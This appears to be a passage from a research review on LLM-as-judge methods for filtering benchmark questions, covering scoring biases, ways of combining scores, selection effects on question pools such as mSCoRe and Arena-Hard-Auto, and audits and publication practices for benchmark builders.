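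The order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues moved each criterion to different places in the list and found a statistically significant change in its scores for 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between the best and worst places averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset.

Leakage between scores could make a filter like mSCoRe's remove the questions its builder most wants. If a high difficulty score makes the judge less likely to rate a question as commonsense, the filter will discard hard commonsense questions. Scoring each rubric in a separate call avoids both problems, but the judge must then process each question once per rubric.

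### Length

Longer text can look better or more demanding than it is, but this effect now seems small for typical answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

An average near zero doesn't rule out large errors on misleading cases. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 hard pairs of answers, many of them included because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Ordinary judges chose correctly only 40% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The collection also includes complicated instructions and flawed reasoning, so length explains only part of the errors. Judges were about 27 points more accurate with criteria written by people than with criteria the models wrote themselves.

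Neither result measures how length affects question ratings. A long question may well get a higher difficulty score just because there is more to read. A builder can test this by adding an irrelevant but harmless sentence to 100 questions and rating them again. If the scores rise, the builder could compare questions only with others of similar length, or instruct the judge to count reasoning steps and see whether the effect disappears.

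### The order and numbering of levels

When models choose a level from a list, they favor some positions over others, as they do with multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues presented the five levels in ten orders, so that each score appeared in every position equally often. An unbiased judge would have picked each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time. The bias tended to be weaker with three or five levels than with two or nine.

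These preferences can change which items rank highest. When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt, averaging over the ten orders instead of repeating the standard order changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts.

Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding worked examples for the lowest and highest levels cut the bias by about a third. Averaging scores over different orders improved agreement with people the most. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten did, while running the standard order ten times gave only 8%.

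Scores also depend on the labels attached to the levels. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted when letters or Roman numerals replaced digits. Kim and colleagues kept every description but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". They then converted the scores back and measured their agreement with the original scores. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, they subtracted this agreement from the judge's agreement with itself when the original prompt was repeated.

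Reversing the numbers lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 98% of the time on a repeat run but only 81% of the time after the reversal, while GPT-5.4 went from 86% to 82%. A builder who looked only at repeat runs would have chosen Gemma as the more dependable judge.

The remedy is to score in both directions and average the results. On a five-level scale, the average is (s + 6 − r)/2, where s is the normal score and r is the reversed one. On the two datasets with graded human ratings, this slightly improved agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases. Scoring in both directions would be especially useful for the mSCoRe difficulty scale, because high numbers mean good in Flow Judge's training examples.

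### The judge's own family

Judges can favour text from related models, partly because the judges and those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge's answers as the answer key for other models. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. A related model is more likely to give the same wrong answer as the judge, which the judge marks as right.

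Malaquias Junior and colleagues saw a possible case of a judge favoring its own model family when judges gave each reply a single overall score. Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first among 16 models, while GPT-4.1 and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 both ranked GPT-5.2 first. With the filtered yes/no criteria, all three judges produced the same ranking. Breaking a judgment into narrow checks may therefore reduce such preferences, though one changed ranking doesn't prove family bias.

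The same thing could happen with questions. If a model wrote a question with a wrong answer key, a related judge may make the same mistake and treat the wrong answer as obvious. GPT-3.5 wrote all the mCSQA questions, so a uniform preference for its style wouldn't change their order. That preference would matter in a pool that mixes human-written questions with questions from several models. The builder can use a judge from an unrelated model family and check whether its scores favour one source more than people's scores do.

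### Judging outside English

A judge may be worse at rating what is ordinary or difficult in a language that made up little of its training data, and Flow AI fine-tuned Flow Judge only on English. But it's hard to say how much worse. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, agreement between three judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 for the factual correctness of answers to questions, 0.55 for the factual correctness of summaries, and 0.42 for sensitivity to irrelevant material. *MÖVE* had no matching English test, so the low figures may reflect the criteria more than the language.

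Sunkavalli's results in English and Portuguese don't all favour English. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the ranking of judges by harshness (rank correlation 0.89), while rewording the English one changed it more (0.56). The essays and rubrics also differed between the languages, so this doesn't show that Portuguese is easier to judge.

A better test would use the same questions in two languages, with native speakers rating both versions. This isn't always possible for commonsense questions, since translation can destroy what a question tests. A practical alternative is to collect human ratings in every language of the benchmark and check the judge against them separately in each. Without this check, using one cutoff for all languages is risky, because a judge that is slightly harsher in Japanese would remove more Japanese questions even if they were just as good.

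### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging reduces the part of an error that changes from one rating to the next. If each of k judges has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of one level and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges' ratings reduces the standard deviation to 0.82 levels, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.71. This assumes that each judge's errors average zero over all questions. If every judge rates questions one level too easy, the average will also be one level too easy.

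In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, variation between repeated runs made up only 7.8% of the total variance in scores. Differences in overall severity between judges made up 16.7%, and differences in how they scored particular essays made up another 14.3%. Averaging repeated runs of one judge reduces only the first of these, while averaging across more judges reduces all three. But 11 of the 12 judges scored below the human reference, and averaging all 12 would still leave the scores about 88 points too low on a 1,000-point scale.

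Correcting a judge's average offset requires human scores. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate and remove each judge's offset, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about particular essays, which a constant correction can't fix.

The offset can also shift if the judge's version changes partway through scoring. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, and the provider withdrew another model during the study. Rescoring the same 20 essays could detect four of the five version changes with a probability of at least 86%. A benchmark builder who expects to add questions later should keep a similar fixed set of questions and have people rate it too.

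With six ratings per question, it is probably better to use two judges from unrelated model families, each rating the question with the levels in three different orders, than to run one judge six times in the same way.

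## What does selecting on the scores do to a benchmark, and how can it be checked?

Averaging ratings makes each score more stable, but the builder still has to use three or four scores to decide whether to keep each seed question. The rule for making that decision can change a benchmark as much as the choice of judge. Keeping only the top-scoring questions also magnifies errors that look minor across the whole pool.

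### Combining the scores

A benchmark builder can set a minimum score on each criterion, take a weighted sum of the scores, or rank the questions by their sums or by one criterion at a time. The choice matters most for questions that score high on one criterion and low on another. A minimum on each criterion would remove such a question, but in a weighted sum its high score can make up for the low one.

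The invented warfarin question showed why a plain sum suits the mSCoRe scales badly. The sum also ranks very different questions equally if their totals match. For example, six combinations of scores add up to 9. One is a 3 on every scale, and another is a 5 for difficulty, a 3 for expandability and a 1 for commonsense-ness, which would describe a very hard question for specialists.

Rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1 gives the criteria equal ranges but not equal influence, which depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose the judge gives 95% of questions a 3 for commonsense-ness and the rest a 2, and spreads its difficulty scores evenly over the five levels. After rescaling, the standard deviation is about 0.11 for commonsense-ness and 0.35 for difficulty, so difficulty has about three times the influence on the order. Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation gives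 too much weight to small differences in commonsense-ness. Dropping from 3 to 2 on commonsense-ness would then lower a question's total more than dropping from 5 to 1 on difficulty, even if the judge would have given it a 3 on a second run.

A sensible compromise is to set minimum scores for the properties a question must have, then rank the questions that pass by the properties the builder wants more of. For a commonsense benchmark, the builder could require a 3 for commonsense-ness and then rank by difficulty. Many questions will still be tied, and the builder can break the ties with pairwise comparisons or a random draw.

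*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a count of yes/no ratings instead. Its pipeline, BenchBuilder, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena. GPT-4-Turbo rated each prompt yes or no on seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers dropped every prompt with fewer than six of these qualities, then sampled 500 of the rest to make a benchmark called Arena-Hard-Auto. They estimated that rating the whole pool cost about $500, or $45 with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

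A count gives each quality equal weight, but a threshold of six out of seven works almost like a minimum on each quality, with one failure allowed. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rated 75,000 of the prompts, 17.9% had at least six qualities but only 0.2%, or about 150 prompts, had all seven. So nearly every prompt that passed was missing exactly one. Some of the qualities, perhaps creativity and technical accuracy, apparently exclude each other, at least as the model applied them.

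### Two criteria in conflict

The mSCoRe rubrics contain a plainer conflict. Ngo and colleagues wanted to prioritise questions that score high on both commonsense-ness and difficulty, but no question can get the top score on both if the judge takes the descriptions literally. The answer to a question at the top level of commonsense-ness "should be apparent to most people", while at the top level of difficulty people reach the answer only through long analysis and persistence, and may need specialised knowledge.

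The conflict starts well below the top of the difficulty scale. Level 3 questions make many people pause, so it is doubtful that their answers are apparent, and level 4 questions take significant effort, so their answers are not apparent.

A builder who requires a 3 for commonsense-ness and at least a 4 for difficulty would therefore end up mainly with questions that the judge rated inconsistently. Some might be excellent, but a disproportionate number would have passed because of a rating error. Ranking questions by the unweighted sum of their scores avoids this problem, but it lets higher difficulty make up for lower commonsense-ness. For example, a question with scores of 2, 4 and 3 (commonsense-ness, difficulty, expandability) totals 9 and ranks above one with 3, 2 and 3, which totals 8.

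The best solution is to have the commonsense-ness scale rate only the knowledge a question requires. The invented question about hiding chocolates takes three steps to answer but uses only facts that nearly everyone knows, so it should get the top score for commonsense-ness. The difficulty scale should account for the steps, and would also have to drop its reference to specialised knowledge. Everyday questions that take real thought, which Ngo and colleagues seem to have wanted, could then score high on both scales.

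### Three illustrations

The figures in the following calculations are invented, but they show how far an imperfect judge can improve a pool.

Suppose that 20% of 10,000 seed questions are suitable, and that a judge accepts 80% of the suitable ones and 15% of the others.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Accepted by one judge | 1,600 | 1,200 | 57% |
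| Accepted by two judges with independent errors | 1,280 | 180 | 88% |

The judge makes the right decision on 84% of the questions, yet 43% of those it accepts are unsuitable, because the pool had four times as many unsuitable questions as suitable ones. If only 5% of the pool had been suitable, the same judge would have produced a shortlist that was 22% suitable. Adding a second judge helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. Since models tend to make the same mistakes, the suitable share would probably fall between 57%, the figure for one judge, and 88%, the figure for two independent judges.

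For the second calculation, suppose difficulty ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with true difficulty, which is close to what the better judges achieved on exam questions, and both follow a bell curve. The top-rated tenth of the pool is then on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in rating, but only 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7 standard deviations above the mean in true difficulty. With a perfect judge, the average true difficulty would also be 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

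Tightening the cutoff from the top tenth of questions by rating to the top hundredth would discard nine out of ten of the remaining questions, but would raise their average difficulty by less than 0.4 standard deviations, to about 1.07 above the average for all questions.

The third calculation is for outcome-based screening, where the builder keeps only the questions a model gets wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer key. The model fails 60% of these, since knowing the right answer doesn't help when the key is wrong, and 20% of the sound ones. The builder keeps 30 questions with wrong keys and 190 sound ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 14%.

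The share of benchmark questions with wrong keys rises as the screening model improves. If the model failed only 5% of the sound questions, that share would be about 39%. The human reviews that followed model screening in *ARCH-B* and *KLEAR* were therefore essential to the method.

### Lost variety

A filter can also narrow what a benchmark covers. Li and colleagues grouped their prompts into 4,000 topics and dropped every topic whose prompts had, on average, fewer than five of the seven qualities. That left a little over 500 topics, about one in eight. The filter dropped greetings (which averaged 2.7) and questions about US presidents (3.2), but kept a topic on image-processing code (5.5).

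The researchers then drew two prompts from each of 250 surviving topics. This kept common topics from crowding out rare ones, but only among the topics that passed the filter. They acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects. That may be acceptable for a test of problem-solving, but it would be a serious fault in a benchmark presented as representative of what people ask chatbots.

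In a commonsense benchmark, selecting for difficulty and expandability might favour situations with people in them over plain facts about objects, because a writer can always extend such a situation by adding another person with another wish. Every mCSQA question comes from a type of link in ConceptNet, such as where something is found, so builders can easily check for this by comparing the mix of link types before and after filtering. If one type has nearly vanished, they can set a quota for each type and select the highest-scoring questions within it.

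It is less clear how much the mix affects the ranking of models. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Data Attributes Insufficiency of Evaluation Benchmarks for LLMs*, tested this on MMLU, an English collection of exam questions, and two similar Chinese benchmarks. They grouped the questions by topic and sampled from each group, then removed questions that GPT-4 labelled as testing the same concept as another. Finally, they evened out the difficulty levels, measured by running 20 models. After each step, they ranked another 40 models and compared the order with the original.

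The rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.976. The largest change was on MMLU's social science questions, where the models moved by about 1.5 places on average after the first step and 2.5 after the third. Liu and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks pay too little attention to redundancy and difficulty. The results seem more reassuring than that, at least for models of widely varying ability. The models tested ranged from half a billion to 110 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable set of questions would put the smallest near the bottom. Having fewer questions could also explain some of the movement. But a shift of two places matters to a builder trying to separate the best five models.

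### Using related models at several stages

OpenAI's models contributed directly or indirectly to every stage of mSCoRe. They wrote the mCSQA questions, helped train the judge and generated the harder variants. mSCoRe then evaluated eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and o1-mini. If OpenAI's models share an error, it could pass through every stage, because no stage includes an outside check.

This circularity can raise or lower a model's score. If a model rates questions by how apparent the answer is, it will probably give higher ratings to questions it can answer, which will raise its own score and those of related models. If the builder instead keeps the questions that a model gets wrong, that model's score falls, and the scores of closely related models probably fall too. A builder who uses both methods can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

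Like the results on the general questions, those on mSCoRe's social questions don't suggest a large advantage for GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B scored almost 9 points higher than GPT-4o before any rewriting and about 8 points higher after three rewrites. GPT-4o may have had a small advantage that Llama's lead hides, but finding out would require rebuilding the benchmark with another company's models.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found a clearer effect in machine translation. Models translated texts from four languages into English, using test sets that they or other models had written. When a model both wrote the test and judged the translations, it ranked itself higher than other models ranked it, sometimes by enough to change the order. The bias was smaller when the model only wrote the test. Multiple-choice benchmarks don't need a model as judge, because a program can compare each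 answer with the key, but having a model write the questions can still introduce bias.

Li and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the model that rated the prompts. They replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Llama 3 70B and built a second benchmark from its ratings. Both versions ranked ten models in nearly the same order as people's votes did, with a rank correlation of 0.96 each. This is good evidence that the choice of rater mattered little for this benchmark. Builders of other benchmarks could easily run the same check, since it requires only a second set of ratings.

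In another, weaker check, they compared GPT-4-Turbo's yes/no ratings of 200 prompts with the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found 85.6% agreement. They call these votes "ground truth", but the agreement only shows that several models applied the definitions in similar ways, and people might have applied them differently.

### Labelling both accepted and rejected questions

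The most direct check is to have people apply the rubric to a sample of questions without seeing the judge's scores. The sample should include rejected questions, which builders often leave out.

In the first illustration, the judge rejected 7,200 questions, of which 400 were suitable. If people labelled 100 accepted and 100 rejected questions, they would find about 57 suitable ones among the accepted and 6 among the rejected. Although 6 in 100 is a low rate, it corresponds to a fifth of all the suitable questions in the pool. The estimate is rough, because finding 6 in 100 is consistent with a loss of anywhere from about 200 to 900 questions, but a sample of accepted questions alone would not show the loss at all. It could also matter which suitable questions the judge rejected. If most of the 400 were about Polish or Japanese customs, the builder would need to fix the rubric.

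*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of sample to test LLM judges that look for three kinds of fault in multiple-choice questions: the question already appears online, the options give the answer away, or the question breaks any of 19 writing rules that educators use. For each kind, the sample had up to ten questions that GPT-5 labelled faulty and up to ten that it labelled sound from each of 12 benchmarks. A random sample might have missed the rarer faults.

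One researcher labelled all the new samples, and a second relabelled some of them and agreed on more than 80%. The best judges had a Cohen's kappa with these labels of 0.61 for giveaway options, 0.53 for the writing rules and 0.44 for online copies. These judges are useful for estimating how common a fault is, but they are often wrong about individual questions.

Their results also show that a model's accuracy has to be judged against the share of violations. On the benchmark questions, where people found a violation in about 26% of the rule checks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 82% of the time. Never reporting a violation would have been right 74% of the time. On a separate set of student exams, where only about 8% of the checks were violations, Gemini was right 86% of the time, but never reporting a violation would have been right about 93% of the time. A builder who labels equal numbers of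 accepted and rejected questions therefore has to weight the results by the size of each group before applying them to the whole pool.

### Comparing with a random selection

Human labels show whether the judge applied the rubric well, but the resulting benchmark may still be no better than a random sample of the pool. The builder can check this by drawing a random set of the same size from the pool and running the same models on both sets.

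The 2023 check by Zheng and colleagues compared prompts from the two ends of the scale. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo was clearer on the high-scoring prompts. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of filtering, because nobody would build a benchmark from the lowest-scoring prompts. Several of the same researchers made a more useful comparison the following year in their work on BenchBuilder, running 20 models on the filtered set and on two random sets of 500 prompts.

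| | Filtered | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models clearly separated | 80.5% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Agreement with human votes on clear differences | 84.2% | 57.5% | 66.1% |
| Rank correlation with human votes | 0.947 | 0.647 | 0.725 |

Two models count as clearly separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their scores don't overlap. For the second row, each pair of models gets 1 if the benchmark and the human votes both clearly separate them and rank them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. The figure is the average over all pairs.

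Filtering separated only about 8 to 11 more of the 190 pairs than random selection did, and its larger benefit was getting the order right. Perhaps most models answer simple prompts about equally well, so the automatic grader's preferences on those prompts depend more on style. The same method gave a similar result on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, where the rank correlation was 0.915 for 250 selected prompts and 0.455 for 250 random ones.

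This is the strongest evidence so far that filtering questions with a rubric can improve a benchmark. But unlike the random sets, BenchBuilder's selection is also spread evenly over topics, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scores. A set spread evenly over topics but chosen without scores would have separated the two effects. The random sets also differ by 8 points on both measures of agreement, which is a good reason to draw more than one.

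A commonsense benchmark has no human votes to match, so the builder would compare error rates for models and for people, as in the *HellaSwag-Pro* study of rewritten questions. If both rates rise after filtering, the remaining questions may be harder for everyone or lower in quality.

The sets need to be fairly large. With 200 questions in each and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a real 5-point effect could easily go undetected in one model's results in one language. Pooling five languages, as mSCoRe's size would allow, reduces the standard error to 1.8 points.

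The average rubric score of the selected questions can't replace these comparisons, because if a builder discards every question below a 7, the average rises whether or not the scores mean anything.

### Auditing the finished benchmark

Some faulty questions can be found only by comparing many language models' answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* starts from the Rasch model, in which every question measures the same ability. If that holds, language models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. A question that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest is suspicious, because weak models may be doing better on it than strong ones.

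One example from a safety benchmark uses "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks than those that understood it. A judge reading the question would have had trouble predicting that.

Experts reviewed the 50 questions that the method ranked most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where it did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real fault. This figure covers only flagged questions, so it doesn't show how many faulty ones the method missed. On GSM8K, an earlier team had labelled 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The method found many of these near the top of its list and far fewer further down. It also led the expert to 16 invalid questions that the earlier team had overlooked. Correcting such faults can greatly change how models rank on a saturated benchmark. After the earlier team's corrections, DeepSeek-R1 moved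 from third-lowest to second place.

The method needs results from many different models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* recommends 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, while Ngo and colleagues tested eight. It also works less well if the benchmark measures several abilities. A sound question about a Thai custom might be easy for an otherwise mediocre model trained on a lot of Thai text, so the question could correlate negatively with the others. Experts should therefore review suspicious questions before the builder deletes any, especially in a benchmark about cultures.

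Balepur and colleagues audited question text instead, using up to 1,000 questions from each of their 12 benchmarks. Their judges found at least two broken writing rules in 93% to 100% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, Social IQa, PIQA and HellaSwag, compared with 43% in ARC, which comes from school science exams. Not every violation ruins a question. For example, the rules forbid "none of the above", which some benchmark builders include on purpose. But the most common problems, unclear wording and implausible wrong options, do matter.

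On average across the benchmarks, models scored 75% on questions with at least two violations and 84% on the others. So a filter that favours questions models get wrong will tend to collect badly written ones. When Balepur and colleagues removed the questions with several violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less.

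They found a similar problem in MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU meant to be harder, with extra wrong options written by a language model. Average accuracy was 63% on MMLU-Pro and 79% on the original. But the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. These are judges' estimates, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the 12-point rise in questions with more than one correct option could explain a good part of the lower accuracy.

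Rewriting faulty questions automatically only partly solves this. Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using the faults their judges had found. The share of questions with at least two faults fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten questions had a new fault. Builders should therefore repeat the audit after any rewriting, and the researchers advise against relying on their tool without human review.

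### What a builder should publish

Most of these checks require the builder to keep the right records, and outsiders can repeat them only if the builder releases those records.

| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full rubrics and prompts, and the judge's exact version and settings | Repeat the ratings |
| Every score for every seed question, including rejected ones | See which criteria shaped the selection, and try other rules |
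| The combination rule, cutoffs and method for breaking ties | Reconstruct the selection |
| Human labels for samples of accepted and rejected questions | Estimate how many unsuitable questions got in and how many suitable ones were lost |
| Results for random selections of the same size | See what the filter changed |
| The models that wrote, rated, rewrote and screened the questions | Look for favouritism towards related models |
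| Expansion yield, if the builder rewrites the questions | Test the expandability scores |
| A dated list of corrections | Compare results from different versions |

Human labels cost the most, and a small project may be able to collect only about 100 per language. The builder already has the scores of every seed question, so releasing them takes almost no work, and other researchers could then add their own labels and random comparisons. A builder who wants to keep the final questions out of training data can still release the scores of those questions without their text, along with the full text of the rejected questions.
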